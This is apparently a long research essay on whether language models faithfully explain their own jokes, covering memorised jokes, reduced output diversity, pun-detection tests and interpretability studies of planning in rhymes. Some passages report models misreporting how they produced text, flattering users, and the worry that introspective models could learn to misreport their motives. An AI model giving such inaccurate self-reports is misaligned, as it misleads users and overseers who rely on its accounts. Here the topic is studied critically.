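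Something similar could happen with puns, because a transformer uses the same network to read and to write. Suppose features for farmland and for a line of work both made "field" more likely when the model wrote the scarecrow joke. When it reads the joke later, those features become active again and lead it to mention both meanings. The joke and the explanation then agree because both come from what the model has learned, even if the explanation uses nothing from when the model wrote the joke.

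The argument fails if the model uses different features to explain puns than to write them. The addition study has evidence on both sides. The model reused an addition feature to work out the year of a journal volume, but when it explained how it had done a sum, it left out the estimate it had made. Lindsey mentions another case, in which Claude seemed to use one mechanism to judge whether it knew a name and separate ones to retrieve facts about it.

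The argument is stronger for puns than for sums, because anyone who understands the scarecrow joke has to find both meanings of "field" in it, while the answer to a sum doesn't show how it was worked out.

Even shared features are not enough if they did not affect the choice of word. A model that has memorized the joke may represent both meanings of "field" but write the word only because it often followed "outstanding in his" in the training data. The common-cause argument is therefore much stronger for puns that a model composes than for puns it has memorized.

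In the original conversation, rereading a joke is hard to separate sharply from looking back at how it came about, because the model's states over the joke are the ones that produced it. The lowest-layer state at "field" mostly identifies the word, while a higher-layer state at "his" may contain the model's reasons for expecting "field". Only an explanation that depends on states of the second kind would use something specific to how the model wrote the joke.

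Definitions of faithfulness differ on whether to count an explanation that is right because of a common cause. It counts under Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, since they require only that an explanation accurately represent the process. It would probably also meet the criterion in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, which is whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's behaviour, because the features that shaped this joke would probably shape the next one too.

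Lindsey would not count the model's explanation as introspection. He requires a report to be grounded, meaning that it would have changed if the internal state had been different. If a model says it is a transformer because it was trained to say so, its report is accurate but not grounded. He also excludes reports that a model could infer from its own earlier output, and anyone can infer the two meanings of "field" from the joke.

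Comșa and Shanahan allow the causal link to pass through text, as it did when Gemini inferred its temperature. One could argue that such a link exists here, because the features led the model to write "field", and "field" led to the explanation. But the explanation is a weak kind of report, because the model would have given the same one if it had recalled the joke. It also would not show privileged access, since another model that had learned the same things about puns could explain the joke equally well.

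### Judging explanations by their use

Many people who ask a chatbot to explain its joke don't care how it wrote the joke. In the position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (July 2026), Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues base a general view of self-explanations on what users need from them. They describe self-explanations as highly plausible and questionably faithful, but potentially very "actionable", meaning that they can help people make informed decisions and act on those decisions.

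They share many of the sceptic's doubts. They think that models lack access to the processes that generate their outputs, and that asking for an explanation may change the decision it is supposed to explain. Models also tend to flatter users and agree with them, which makes their explanations more convincing but not more accurate. The paper also objects to the usual tests of faithfulness and measures of plausibility. A medical explanation that impresses a layperson may not convince a doctor, and people can have different but equally valid reasons for the same judgement. This last point applies to jokes, since two listeners may laugh at the same line for different reasons.

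Herrewijnen and colleagues propose three uses for self-explanations:

- **Translation.** A model could put the output of technical explanation methods into plain language and adapt it to the reader. Because it might distort that output, the paper recommends safeguards such as a separate verification step.
- **Decision support.** People could treat an explanation as an argument to examine. A medical model, for example, could set out the evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor.
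- **Deliberation.** Several models could argue for different positions, so that a group considers more possibilities before it decides.

The paper suggests judging the second use by experiments that compare people's decisions with and without the explanations, on measures such as accuracy, time and workload. It reports no such experiments, so its claim that self-explanations are useful remains a proposal.

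A model's explanation of a joke can be useful even if it doesn't reflect how the model produced the joke, because people can check the explanation against the joke itself. Someone learning English can find out from it that "outstanding" also sounds like "out standing". A comedian can use it to see which word in the set-up supports the second meaning, and keep that word when shortening the line. An editor can ask for several readings of a joke to find out whether any of them is offensive.

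Other uses do depend on how the model wrote the joke. Suppose a company's chatbot keeps making fun of one competitor and, when asked why, answers that the competitor's name is good for puns. That may be true, but if the real cause is a bias from training, an engineer who accepts the answer will leave the bias in place. Similarly, an explanation that the model built a pun from two meanings would reassure someone who wants to publish the joke as new, but it would mislead them if the model had recalled the joke from a website.

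Lindsey hopes that models with better introspection could explain the motivations behind their actions, but he warns that they might also learn to misreport those motivations. He thinks research on models' internals might then matter most for building "lie detectors" to check what models report about themselves. Such a detector would have to test whether an explanation is faithful, even if the explanation is helpful in other ways.

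Herrewijnen and colleagues accept much of this. They write that usefulness complements faithfulness but does not replace it, and that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon". Yet they also say that an explanation used as an argument does not get its value from revealing how the model reached its conclusion. These statements are hard to reconcile as general rules. People need a faithful explanation when they act on a claim about the model, as the engineer does, but not when they act on a claim about the world that they can check, as the comedian does.

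Their statement that models lack access to their own processes is too strong when a model explains a joke in the same conversation where it wrote it. The model gets no separate record of what it did, but it can still use many of the internal states from when it wrote the joke.

### Where the views part

The usefulness view differs from the other two mainly over what an explanation is for, which no experiment can settle. But the sceptic and the defender of partial faithfulness disagree about facts. They disagree about how often a model builds a joke rather than recalling one. They also disagree about whether the double meaning is already active in the model's internal states before it writes the punchline, and whether it affects the words that follow. When a model writes notes first, it is also unclear whether the joke depends on them.

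The sceptic also expects the explanation to stay the same if a researcher changes the model's earlier states but not the text, while a defender of partial faithfulness expects at least some of it to change. If the defender is right, a researcher might also be able to predict what the model would write in response to a slightly different request better from its own explanations than from another model's explanations of the same jokes.

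## Recalled jokes, new jokes and jokes that fail

If a model cites wordplay to explain the scarecrow joke, the faithfulness of that explanation depends on whether the model recalled the joke. Early evidence suggested that chatbots mostly recall their jokes.

### ChatGPT's 25 jokes

In January 2023, Jentzsch and Kersting asked ChatGPT for a joke a thousand times, using ten wordings and starting a new conversation each time. It told 1,008 jokes, because one wording sometimes produced several at once. Removing exact duplicates left 348 replies, and ignoring differences in openers such as "How about this one" left 128, many of which were the same pun in slightly different words. Twenty-five jokes and their variants made up over 90% of the 1,008.

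The scarecrow joke came up 140 times. Jokes about a tomato, a maths book and atoms came up about 120 times each, so these four made up half of the jokes ChatGPT told. At these rates, two people who each asked for a joke would have roughly a 1 in 13 chance of hearing the same one.

The number of times ChatGPT told each joke fits a language model better than the fixed list the researchers had suspected it might be using. A program that picked evenly from a list of 25 jokes would have told each one about 37 times, but ChatGPT told some of them only five times. After "Why did the", a language model gives every possible next word some probability, and once the sampling procedure has drawn "scarecrow", the rest of a well-known joke follows almost automatically.

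Jentzsch and Kersting found all 25 jokes online in the same wording. They concluded that ChatGPT had probably memorised the most frequent ones, perhaps during the stage of training that uses people's ratings. They could not check this, because OpenAI had not published the training data.

About half of the remaining jokes were altered versions of the 25. In one, a duck crosses the playground to get to the other slide. In another, a man puts his money in the blender because he "wanted to make time fly", which is the punchline of a joke about a watch. When the researchers asked for jokes on particular subjects, ChatGPT produced newer jokes, but some weren't funny. In one of these, a cat put a paw in the air because it wanted to catch a snowflake.

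ChatGPT explained each joke in a new conversation. The 23 explanations that the researchers accepted are therefore evidence of how well it could interpret a joke, but not of whether it could report how it had produced one.

The researchers were also fairly generous in judging explanations. They accepted ChatGPT's claim that the tomato turned red because "dressing" can mean looking nice, and the tomato was embarrassed by such a nice-looking salad. Most people would say that the tomato turned red because it saw the salad getting dressed.

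### Repetition in newer models

Researchers still cite ChatGPT's 25 jokes, which are now more than three years old. Tikhonov and Ivanov (2026), in *Imfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, give them as a reason to build a joke-writing system that filters out repeats. Newer models also repeat themselves on other tasks. Paglieri, Cross and colleagues found in *Persona Generators* (2026) that a model simply asked to invent a diverse set of people typically produces a set clustered around stereotypes.

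The evidence about short stories is more detailed. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) used five plain requests, such as "Write a story", to collect 20,000 stories from four models by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI. Just over half of the stories contained a lighthouse, and 26.5% had a character called Elias. 88.3% contained at least one of just 11 words, including "keeper", "Mara" and "clockmaker". The Claude model titled 56% of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

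The models' stories differed in wording but reused a small stock of names, jobs and places, whereas ChatGPT had repeated its jokes word for word. A model could also write jokes this way, by putting a new animal or profession into a familiar question and answer. The text of such a joke would be new, but the model would have recalled most of its structure.

### Why models settle on a few answers

A model trained on thousands of web pages that contain the same joke will give that joke a high probability. Later training on people's ratings can raise it further. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), which draws on work by Zhang and colleagues from 2025, people who rate replies tend to favour those the model was already likely to produce, even when the alternatives are just as correct. Collecting more ratings does not remove this tendency, called typicality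 bias, because the new ratings also favour familiar text.

A little algebra shows how much difference this can make. Training on ratings usually limits how far a model may move from its earlier version. In the standard treatment, the best compromise gives each reply y a probability of

p(y) ∝ p₀(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

where p₀ is the earlier model's probability, r is the rating, and a higher β holds the model closer to its earlier version. Suppose that the rating is the reply's quality, q(y), plus a bonus for familiarity, α log p₀(y). Then

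p(y) ∝ p₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(q(y) / β)

If the earlier model told one of two equally good jokes four times as often as the other, the new model will tell it 16 times as often when α equals β, and 64 times as often when α is twice β. This is like lowering the sampling temperature, but for whole jokes instead of single words.

Researchers disagree about which stage of training makes a model's writing less varied. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study that attributes the loss to training on preferences and finds that the previous stage, fine-tuning on example replies, preserves variety. But Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, report that fine-tuning already reduces variety. They think the model learns too little from rare patterns in the examples and loses some of its earlier knowledge. *Fine-Tuning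 Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that fine-tuning can leave a model either less varied or more varied than the data it should imitate. Some of this disagreement may come from different baselines, since a model can become less varied than it was before and still be more varied than that data.

If typicality bias is the cause, the less common jokes are still in the model, and a different request might elicit them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a method called verbalized sampling. The user asks for something like "5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities", and a program picks one of the five according to the probabilities the model wrote.

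Those written probabilities are a kind of self-report, but they can't accurately describe what the model does when someone asks it for a single joke. If they did, drawing from them would produce the same few jokes. The method also adds a cause that the model has no access to. If the user asks why it told the joke about the mugged coffee, part of the true answer is that a program outside the model randomly picked the fourth joke.

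### Tracing a story to its training data

Hamilton and Mimno looked for the source of the lighthouse stories in OLMo 3's training data, which the Allen Institute for AI has made public. They first ruled out ordinary fiction. "Elias" appeared about 2,400 times per million words in the generated stories, but 2.7 times per million in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels. The web pages from OLMo 3's first stage of training used the 11 words about as rarely as the novels did.

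Their search of the later stages was more successful and found 78,958 stories. The 11 words were more common there, but only 3,053 of those stories contained any of them. The share rose from 3.0% in the example replies to 8.0% in the preference data and 10.9% in the data for the last stage, reinforcement learning. Hamilton and Mimno concluded that frequency in the data cannot explain why the lighthouse became so common in the models' stories. They speculate that training steers models away from stories with adult content or copyrighted characters, which were common in the data, and that the lighthouse keeper is among the remaining safe material.

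Hamilton and Mimno matched words but did not remove the 3,053 stories and retrain the model, so they have not shown that the name Elias would disappear without those stories. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* therefore goes too far in describing their work as an "end-to-end attribution" of the pattern to its source documents.

The result is a reason not to infer how common a joke was in a model's training data from how often the model repeats it. ChatGPT told the scarecrow joke more often than the tomato joke, but that may be because raters liked it better or because it was harmless. The comparison with stories is limited, since all 25 of ChatGPT's jokes could be found by an ordinary web search, whereas the lighthouse story is a pattern with no single original.

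### How to show that a model recalled a joke

A web search can show that a joke is old, but not that it was in the training data. Researchers can check this directly only for models with open data. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) compares the n-grams (runs of n consecutive words) in a model's output with those in its training data. It also cites earlier findings that models memorise more when they are larger and when a passage occurs more often in the data.

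A match for a joke has to cover both the set-up and the punchline. The phrase "outstanding in his field" also appears in tributes and job references, so matching those four words alone doesn't show that a text contains the joke. A search for exact wording will also miss a version in which the scarecrow wins a prize instead of an award.

Even a perfect match shows only that the model could have copied the joke. Puns are short, and two people can easily invent the same one. A further test would be to spoil the set-up and see whether the model still writes the old ending. Let s be the scarecrow set-up, s′ the same question about a lifeguard, and y the punchline "Because he was outstanding in his field". A researcher with access to the model's probabilities could compare

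P(y | s′) / P(y | s)

The pun fails with "lifeguard" because lifeguards do not stand in fields. If the ratio is close to 1, the model writes the punchline regardless of the word that makes it a pun, which suggests that it memorised the joke. A ratio close to 0 is harder to interpret. The model may have fitted its ending to the set-up, or it may have memorised the whole joke and need the word "scarecrow" to recall it. ChatGPT's blender joke looks like an accidental version of this test, because ChatGPT gave a punchline about time even though the set-up no longer mentioned a watch.

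The most convincing experiment would be to train two models that differ only in whether their data included the joke. If the model that had seen the joke told it and the other didn't, recall would be the obvious explanation. Training both is affordable for small models, but hardly for models the size of ChatGPT.

Making recall unlikely from the start is easier. The SemEval-2026 competition that Tikhonov and Ivanov entered required jokes that responded to a given news headline or contained certain words. A model cannot have memorised a joke about a headline newer than its training data, although it can still fit the headline into an old joke pattern.

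Tikhonov and Ivanov's entry came first in English and Chinese. It had Claude and GPT models list and refine associations, then combine them into jokes, 50 for each task. The program removed near-duplicates, and a separate statistical model, trained on people's choices between pairs of jokes, ranked the rest. Tikhonov and Ivanov think choosing the best joke is now harder than producing many.

A joke from this system is probably new, and its wordplay may well have guided the model that wrote it. But the audience hears that joke rather than the others because the ranking put it first. The language model could accurately explain how it reached the pun and still be unable to explain why the joke ranked first.

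### Remote and immediate causes

Suppose a model has recalled the scarecrow joke and says it told the joke because "field" has two meanings. This answer can be defended. People repeated the joke because the pun works, so it ended up on many web pages. If "field" had only one meaning, nobody would have passed the joke on, and the model would never have learned it. Raters may also have rewarded the joke because they found it funny. Tikhonov and Ivanov make a related point, that the polished jokes people compare with a model's output have been "socially selected", for instance by comedians or by popularity online.

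So the double meaning is an indirect cause of what the model wrote. It influenced the people who invented, shared and rated the joke years earlier. The immediate causes are whatever happened inside the model when it answered the request, which may have been only a strong tendency to continue a familiar text.

Many people remember the lengths of the months with the rhyme that begins "Thirty days hath September". It has lasted for centuries partly because "September" rhymes with "November". But a child reciting it says "November" because she has memorized the verse. If she said she had been looking for a word to rhyme with "September", she would be right that the words rhyme but wrong about how she came to say "November".

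The same distinction can be put in terms of interventions. Let θ stand for the trained model and J for the joke. If both meanings of "field" matter only through training, then blocking one of them inside the finished model should make no difference:

P(J | θ, one meaning blocked) = P(J | θ)

If the probability falls, the meaning also influenced how the model wrote the joke. A model could use a joke's meaning to finish it even if it had memorised the joke. Finding out whether a model represents a punchline before writing it would require experiments on its internal states.

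A remote cause also does little to explain why the model told this joke and not another, because the tomato joke and the atoms joke have double meanings too.

A remote cause also doesn't make the statement "I chose 'field' for its two meanings" faithful if the model only recalled the joke. A faithful answer would be something like "This is a well-known joke, and I probably repeated it. People like it because 'field' has two meanings." ChatGPT would have given the explanation in the second sentence anyway. Models tend to leave out the first sentence, although they could often work it out from the joke alone.

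### What models do with broken puns

Memory can also shape the explanation. Jentzsch and Kersting removed the pun from ChatGPT's most frequent jokes but kept the odd subject and the question-and-answer form. ChatGPT still classified a little under half of these as jokes. When they also removed the odd subject, it classified none of them as jokes.

Zangari and Marcuzzo (2025), in *Pun Unintended*, ran a larger version of this test on seven models from 2024 and early 2025. They took 200 puns, such as "Long fairy tales have a tendency to dragon", which plays on "drag on". They replaced the punning word in four ways, each meant to ruin the joke. They asked the models whether each sentence contained a pun and, in most versions of the prompt, which two words produced it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of the models, each with the prompt that had worked best for it in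 an earlier test.

| Sentence | Example ending | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pun | dragon | 92.8 | 90.5 | 99.8 |
| Synonym of the pun word | wyvern | 37.3 | 35.2 | 25.5 |
| Synonym of the second word | prolong | 58.7 | 51.5 | 35.3 |
| Similar-sounding nonsense | brag gone | 32.5 | 23.3 | 10.5 |
| Random word | tick | 57.5 | 49.2 | 41.8 |
| Unrelated sentence without a pun | (none) | 99.0 | 94.0 | 84.7 |

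DeepSeek-R1 recognised nearly every real pun, but it also found a pun in about nine out of ten sentences that contained similar-sounding nonsense. The models were much better at rejecting unrelated sentences, so they were responding to a sentence's resemblance to a pun, not calling everything a pun.

Familiar phrasing also misled the models. Zangari and Marcuzzo also tested sentences such as "I used to be a comedian, but my life became chaotic", which follows a well-known joke format but contains no pun. Of the sentences GPT-4o labeled as containing a pun, 97.9% did in an existing collection and 79.7% did in this test.

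Five native English speakers then examined 80 wrong answers from each of the three models. The most common fault was a meaning that nothing in the sentence supported, which appeared in 66 of GPT-4o's 80 answers. In 50 cases, it had also paired two words that did not look or sound enough alike to make a pun.

Some wrong answers referred to the original pun, even though the researchers had replaced one of its words. Given the sentence "German sausage jokes are just the sausage", GPT-4o said that the pun was on "the wurst", evidently the original wording. DeepSeek-R1 read a question about whether a computer-literate dog's bark would be "worse than his octet" and named "octet" and "bite" as the punning words. An octet is a group of eight bits, better known as a byte, so the model had recovered the original pun on "byte" and "bite". Zangari and Marcuzzo suggest that models may be "fixing" broken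 puns in this way. They also suspect that models trained to please people tend to agree that there is a pun when asked about one.

These results complicate the sceptic's view that a model explains a joke by reading the finished text. The models did read the text, but some of what they reported came from jokes they already knew. If a model treats its own jokes the same way, it may slightly garble an old pun and then explain the original. That explanation would misdescribe what the model wrote but correctly reflect the pun it came from.

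Newer models may do better on these sentences. Zangari and Marcuzzo also admit that some of their replacements may have created accidental puns, and that the models' training data probably included many of the originals.

### Harder jokes

Most of this research uses puns, which are the easiest jokes to explain. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (Loakman, Thorne and Lin, 2025) covers a wider range, with 150 jokes of each of four types: puns on words spelled the same, puns on words that sound similar, general jokes from Reddit, and Reddit jokes about people and events in the news. Eight models explained all 600 jokes, producing 4,800 explanations. One of the researchers scored each explanation from 0 to 5 for accuracy and for completeness, and counted it as good if it got at least 4 on both. Two people outside the team scored a sample of 320, and they agreed with the researcher on whether an explanation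 was good about 80% of the time.

No model explained all four types reliably. Puns on two meanings of one spelling were the easiest, followed by puns on words that sound alike. The Reddit jokes were harder, and those about the news were the hardest. GPT-4o did best on every type. In a statistical model of the results, the coefficient for larger models was 1.707. On the usual coding, this means their odds of a good explanation were about 5.5 times those of smaller models. The two models trained to reason before answering did worse than most of the others.

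One of the news jokes depended on a 2018 craze in which teenagers dared each other to eat Tide laundry pods. Of the models that Loakman and colleagues compared on this joke, only the larger ones identified the reference. GPT-4o Mini, one of the smaller models, explained that teenagers are messy eaters. This is sensible enough that a reader who had never heard of the craze might accept it.

The models' training data probably included most of these jokes, since the Reddit ones date from 2008 to 2019. Loakman and colleagues think it was much less likely to include explanations of them, because people on Reddit rarely need to explain a popular joke. A model could therefore recall a joke perfectly without being able to explain why it is funny. If it then gave a wrong explanation as its reason for telling the joke, it would be wrong about both the joke and why the model told it.

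By contrast, people have explained the scarecrow joke many times in print, so a model may have memorised the explanation along with the joke. In that case, a flawless explanation would not even be good evidence that the model can analyse puns.

### When the joke fails

Failed jokes are useful for studying how a model works because the model is unlikely to have recalled them whole. People do not pass on jokes that make no sense. For example, ChatGPT told the joke about the cookie that went to the gym "to get a-cookie-dized" once in 1,008 attempts, and that word probably did not come from a popular web page.

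ChatGPT explained the joke as a pun on "categorized". This does not make the joke funny, but if the model did build the word that way, the explanation would be accurate, even though the idea was bad. A better explanation that found a clever link between biscuits and exercise would then be false.

A better explanation can therefore be weaker evidence of how the model wrote the joke. For a good pun, the explanation that readers like best is also the one that any reader could supply. An explanation that no reader would have thought of at least might have come from the writing process, though the model might also have invented it afterward. ChatGPT explained the cookie joke in a conversation where it had not written the joke, so it was able to come up with "categorized" from the text alone. "Exercised" is just as good a guess, and it suits a gym better.

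A researcher with access to a model could test which of the two is right. If the strange word came from "exercised", it should become less likely when the cookie goes to a library, where people rarely exercise. If it came from "categorized", the library should make it more likely, since libraries sort things into categories. The researcher could also ask for the explanation many times, both in the conversation where the model wrote the joke and in new ones. If "categorized" came up much more often in the original conversation, something besides the joke's words would have to account for the difference.

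The blender joke would be a harder case. ChatGPT most likely attached the ending of one joke to the beginning of another. But a reader trying to make sense of a man who blends his money to make time fly will soon think of the saying that time is money. A model could easily give that saying as its explanation, which would present a recall error as a deliberate pun.

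## Whether the wordplay is in place before the punchline is written

Explaining the blender joke as a deliberate pun on "time is money" implies that the pun came first and guided the words. A model makes the same kind of claim if it says of the scarecrow joke, "I wanted a pun on 'field', so I built the set-up around someone who stands in one." That can be true only if the model's internal states represented the double meaning before it wrote "scarecrow", and this made "scarecrow" more likely. A weaker claim is that the model chose the punchline to fit both the scarecrow and the award. That requires the double meaning to be represented only by the time the punchline begins.

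The word "field" is weak evidence that the model planned the pun, because a model could write it just to complete the stock phrase "outstanding in his field". We need to find out whether the pun influenced the earlier choices of "scarecrow", "award" and "outstanding".

### Forward and backward planning

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, divide planning into two parts. In forward planning, the internal state at an early token represents some property of a word the model will write later. In backward planning, the model uses that representation to choose the words in between.

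Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a higher bar. They require the early representation to cause the later word, which must be at least two tokens away. Let h be the internal state at token i, h′ the same state after a researcher has removed the representation, and w the later word. Forward planning then means that

P(w at token i + k | h) > P(w at token i + k | h′), with k > 1

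Backward planning means that the representation also affects the tokens between i and i + k, and makes them a better lead-up to w.

Their example is "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But it would write "is" after "Texas" whatever the capital was, so the sentence involves no backward planning. By contrast, a model that continues "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant" needs some information about the noun before it can choose "an" over "a".

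In the scarecrow joke, the model is planning forward if it already represents the pun on "field" at the question mark and that representation helps produce the ending. If the representation also makes "outstanding" more likely, the model is planning backward within the punchline. The model's claim that it built the set-up around the pun is true only if it planned backward over a longer distance, from "field" to "scarecrow".

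### The carrot and the rabbit

The best-known evidence of planning comes from rhyme. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model whose addition they traced, to complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Choosing the most probable token at each step, the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

When the researchers worked back from "rabbit", the word at the end of the second line, they found important causes at the line break, before that line began. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" had activated features for words that would rhyme, including "rabbit" and "habit". These made the model more likely to end the line with "rabbit". The researchers had expected the model to improvise, finding a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

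They then changed these features to see what would happen:

- **Suppressing "rabbit".** The model tended to end the line with "habit" instead, and it changed the words before the ending too. Maar and colleagues quote one such line, "His hunger was a powerful habit".
- **Moving the intervention.** The researchers weakened "rabbit" and "habit" and added a feature for "green" from another poem, at one token at a time. This changed the last word only when they did it at the line break.
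- **Tracing a word in the middle.** The "rabbit" features at the line break also fed features for comparisons, which helped to produce the word "like". So the planned ending had shaped the sentence that led to it.
- **Trying other poems.** They injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases.

For example, the model originally followed "The silver moon casts its gentle light" with a line ending in "night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." One printed example for "rabbit" ends with "a timid hare", which suggests that the feature represented something about the animal as well as the word.

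When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature and the line changed, they showed that the model had been using that feature. The 70% figure for injection shows only that the model can write towards a word that someone else has put there, even when the word fits badly, as in a poem about a chatbot "who tried to be helpful and green". Suppression is the more relevant test of a self-explanation, because the explanation is about what the model did without interference.

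Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their tools missed the features in the rest, or the model doesn't always plan.

In the couplet experiment, Haiku was not asked to explain its line. If it had said that it compared hunger to a rabbit to make a rhyme, it would have been largely right, unlike in its explanation of how it did addition.

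### Three studies of open models

Outsiders cannot inspect Claude's internal states, so other researchers have looked for planning in models that anyone can download.

Maar and colleagues tested 23 of these, with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They used ten groups of rhyming words and had another model write 105 first lines for each. To turn a rhyme with "wing" into a rhyme with "light", they computed a steering vector:

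s = 1.5 × (average state for lines ending in "-ight" − average state for lines ending in "-ing")

They added it at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the line break. In nearly all the models, the steered couplets had the new rhyme about as often as ordinary couplets had the correct one. The words in the middle of the second line changed too. After a line about a bird's wing, Gemma2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing" without steering and "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" with it.

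One test for backward planning removes the last word from the second line of a couplet and has the model fill the gap without seeing the first line. If the model wrote "And stood for years, enduring every" towards a rhyme with "brick", it should fill the gap with such a rhyme, such as "trick", more often than chance. All the models did this with their own lines. When they had been steered towards a different rhyme while writing the line, they recovered the new rhyme at about the same rate.

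Maar and colleagues also steered models at the question mark of a question whose answer was a noun. This made the models give a different noun and, when necessary, switch between "a" and "an" before it. The task resembles the scarecrow joke more than a couplet does, because the joke is also a question followed by an answer. But the article comes just before the noun, so the main result shows planning over only a very short distance. Maar and colleagues concluded that planning is a universal mechanism in language models, though weaker in small ones.

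Hanna and Ameisen were more cautious in their study of five Qwen-3 models from Alibaba, with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. Only the largest consistently wrote "an" when the next word required it. Removing its features for the planned noun, such as "accountant", made the correct "an" less likely. Models that had wrongly written "a" often improved when the researchers multiplied their own features for the noun by five.

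The largest model rhymed couplets correctly about 60% of the time, but mostly without planning the second line. As it neared the end of that line, features that mark the end of a line of poetry became active. These led it to retrieve the sound it had to match from the end of the first line. When the researchers replaced the features for that sound, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time.

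This is forward planning, because information at the end of the first line caused the later rhyme. To check for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from both the original line and the line written under steering, then had the steered model complete each one. It produced the new rhyme about equally often in both, so the steered line led up to the new rhyme no better than the original did. With steering turned off, the model completed even the steered lines with the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time.

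A few couplets did show planning over a short distance. In some of the 14-billion-parameter model's lines, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". In ordinary prose, steering with such features sometimes produced a whole phrase that suited the word, more often in larger models.

### Finding a word and using it

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, asked whether information about a rhyme is present at the line break and, separately, whether the model uses it. They tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, the largest with 70 billion parameters.

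For the first question they used probes. A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to predict something from a model's internal state, here the word that will complete the rhyme:

p = softmax(W·h + b)

Training adjusts the probe's parameters, W and b, but does not change the model. Ma and Rui trained probes on 1,000 couplets and tested them on 200 others. In larger models, the state at the line break contained a good deal of information about the rhyme word, which came about eight tokens later on average. In ordinary prose, probes trained to predict the token eight positions ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

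They then used activation patching, which copies an internal state from one run of the model into another. For example, while the model completes a couplet whose first line ends in "fright", they might insert the state from a line that is identical except that it ends in "fear". If the model then rhymes with "fear", it was using the state they replaced. In one case, it finished with "and hoped that someone would appear". The table gives the percentage of completions that switched to the other rhyme when they replaced the states in all layers at one token.

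| Model | State replaced at the last word of line one | State replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 27B | 85 | 67 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90 | 0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama-3 70B | 75 | 2 |

Only Gemma-3 27B relied on information at the line break to produce its rhyme. Around layer 30, that information moved to the line break from the last word of the first line, mostly through five attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens. The other models relied on that last word throughout, even when a probe could detect the rhyme at the line break.

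A successful probe does not show that a model uses the information the probe detects. The model's activations at a line break may encode the sound of the previous word because the model attends to nearby text, and later computation may not use that information. Hanna and Ameisen give the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict numbers far ahead even though the model doesn't need a plan to write them.

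A memorised joke is much like that series. By the end of the scarecrow set-up, only one ending is likely, so a probe at the question mark would probably find "field" whether the model was working out the pun or reciting it.

### What the disagreement is about

Maar and colleagues say planning is universal, while Hanna and Ameisen think models with up to 14 billion parameters rarely plan more than one token ahead. Much of this disagreement comes from what each study counts as a plan.

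Steering a model's state at "fright", the last word of the first line, is close to changing the word itself. A model that picks its rhyme only near the end of the second line would still switch to the new rhyme. Steering there therefore shows that the model uses the word's sound, but not that it has already chosen a word to end the second line. The evidence from Claude is stronger because Lindsey and colleagues found features for particular words, and suppressing them changed the rest of the line.

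The tests of backward planning also differ. Maar and colleagues hid the first line, so the model could get the rhyme only from the second line. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and the steering in place, so the model could get the rhyme from them and relied less on the second line. A modest amount of backward planning could therefore be detected by the first test but missed by the second.

The two papers' findings about the mechanism are more similar. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that read the rhyme from the end of the first line and usually mattered only towards the end of the second. The Qwen-3 models retrieved the rhyme at about the same stage. The most likely explanation is that most of these open models keep the required sound available and adapt the last few words to it. Planning a whole line around a chosen word seems to be less common.

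Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, shows how easily the term "planning" can be applied too broadly. Steering Gemma 2 2B towards "around" raised the word's probability from about 5 in 100 million to 46%, but only when applied at the last token before the rhyme. The paper first presented this as a replication of the Claude result. The July 2026 version adds that the same intervention at the line break has no effect in the small models tested. Influencing the very next word does not meet Hanna and Ameisen's definition of planning.

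Jacopin also tried six simpler methods on the same model, including steering by differences between average states, and none changed the rhyme. Maar and colleagues succeeded with a similar kind of steering, so a failed intervention may mean only that the researcher used the wrong method or applied it at the wrong token.

In all three larger studies, at least some signs of planning grow stronger with model size. The chatbots most people use may therefore plan more than these open models, but we can't tell from these studies how much more.

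### The nearest work on puns

No published study appears to have tested puns the way these papers tested rhymes. The closest is *Do LLMs Know What a Pun Is?*, a demonstration project for the university course Neural Mechanics. It tested five of Meta's Llama models on 205 unfinished sentences, such as "The dangerous iPhone was arrested and charged with". The literal ending is a word like "assault", and the pun is "battery".

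The smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, completed the pun 16% of the time, and the largest, with 405 billion, did so 41% of the time. In a sentence about a crab who would not share his toys, the smaller models wrote "greedy", while the largest always wrote "shellfish". In a sentence about a tailor who won his court case because he had an excellent "suit", every model wrote "lawyer" instead of the pun.

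The project then took 50 sentences that models usually finish literally and put two other sentences before each, either both with literal endings or both with punning ones. According to the project's page *Experiments*, the punning sentences raised the share of puns from 14% to 52% in a model with 70 billion parameters, and from 22% to 64% in the largest model. In the model with 8 billion parameters, the share rose only from 8% to 10%. The page describes this as a sharp transition, but the project tested no sizes between 8 and 70 billion, so the change could be gradual.

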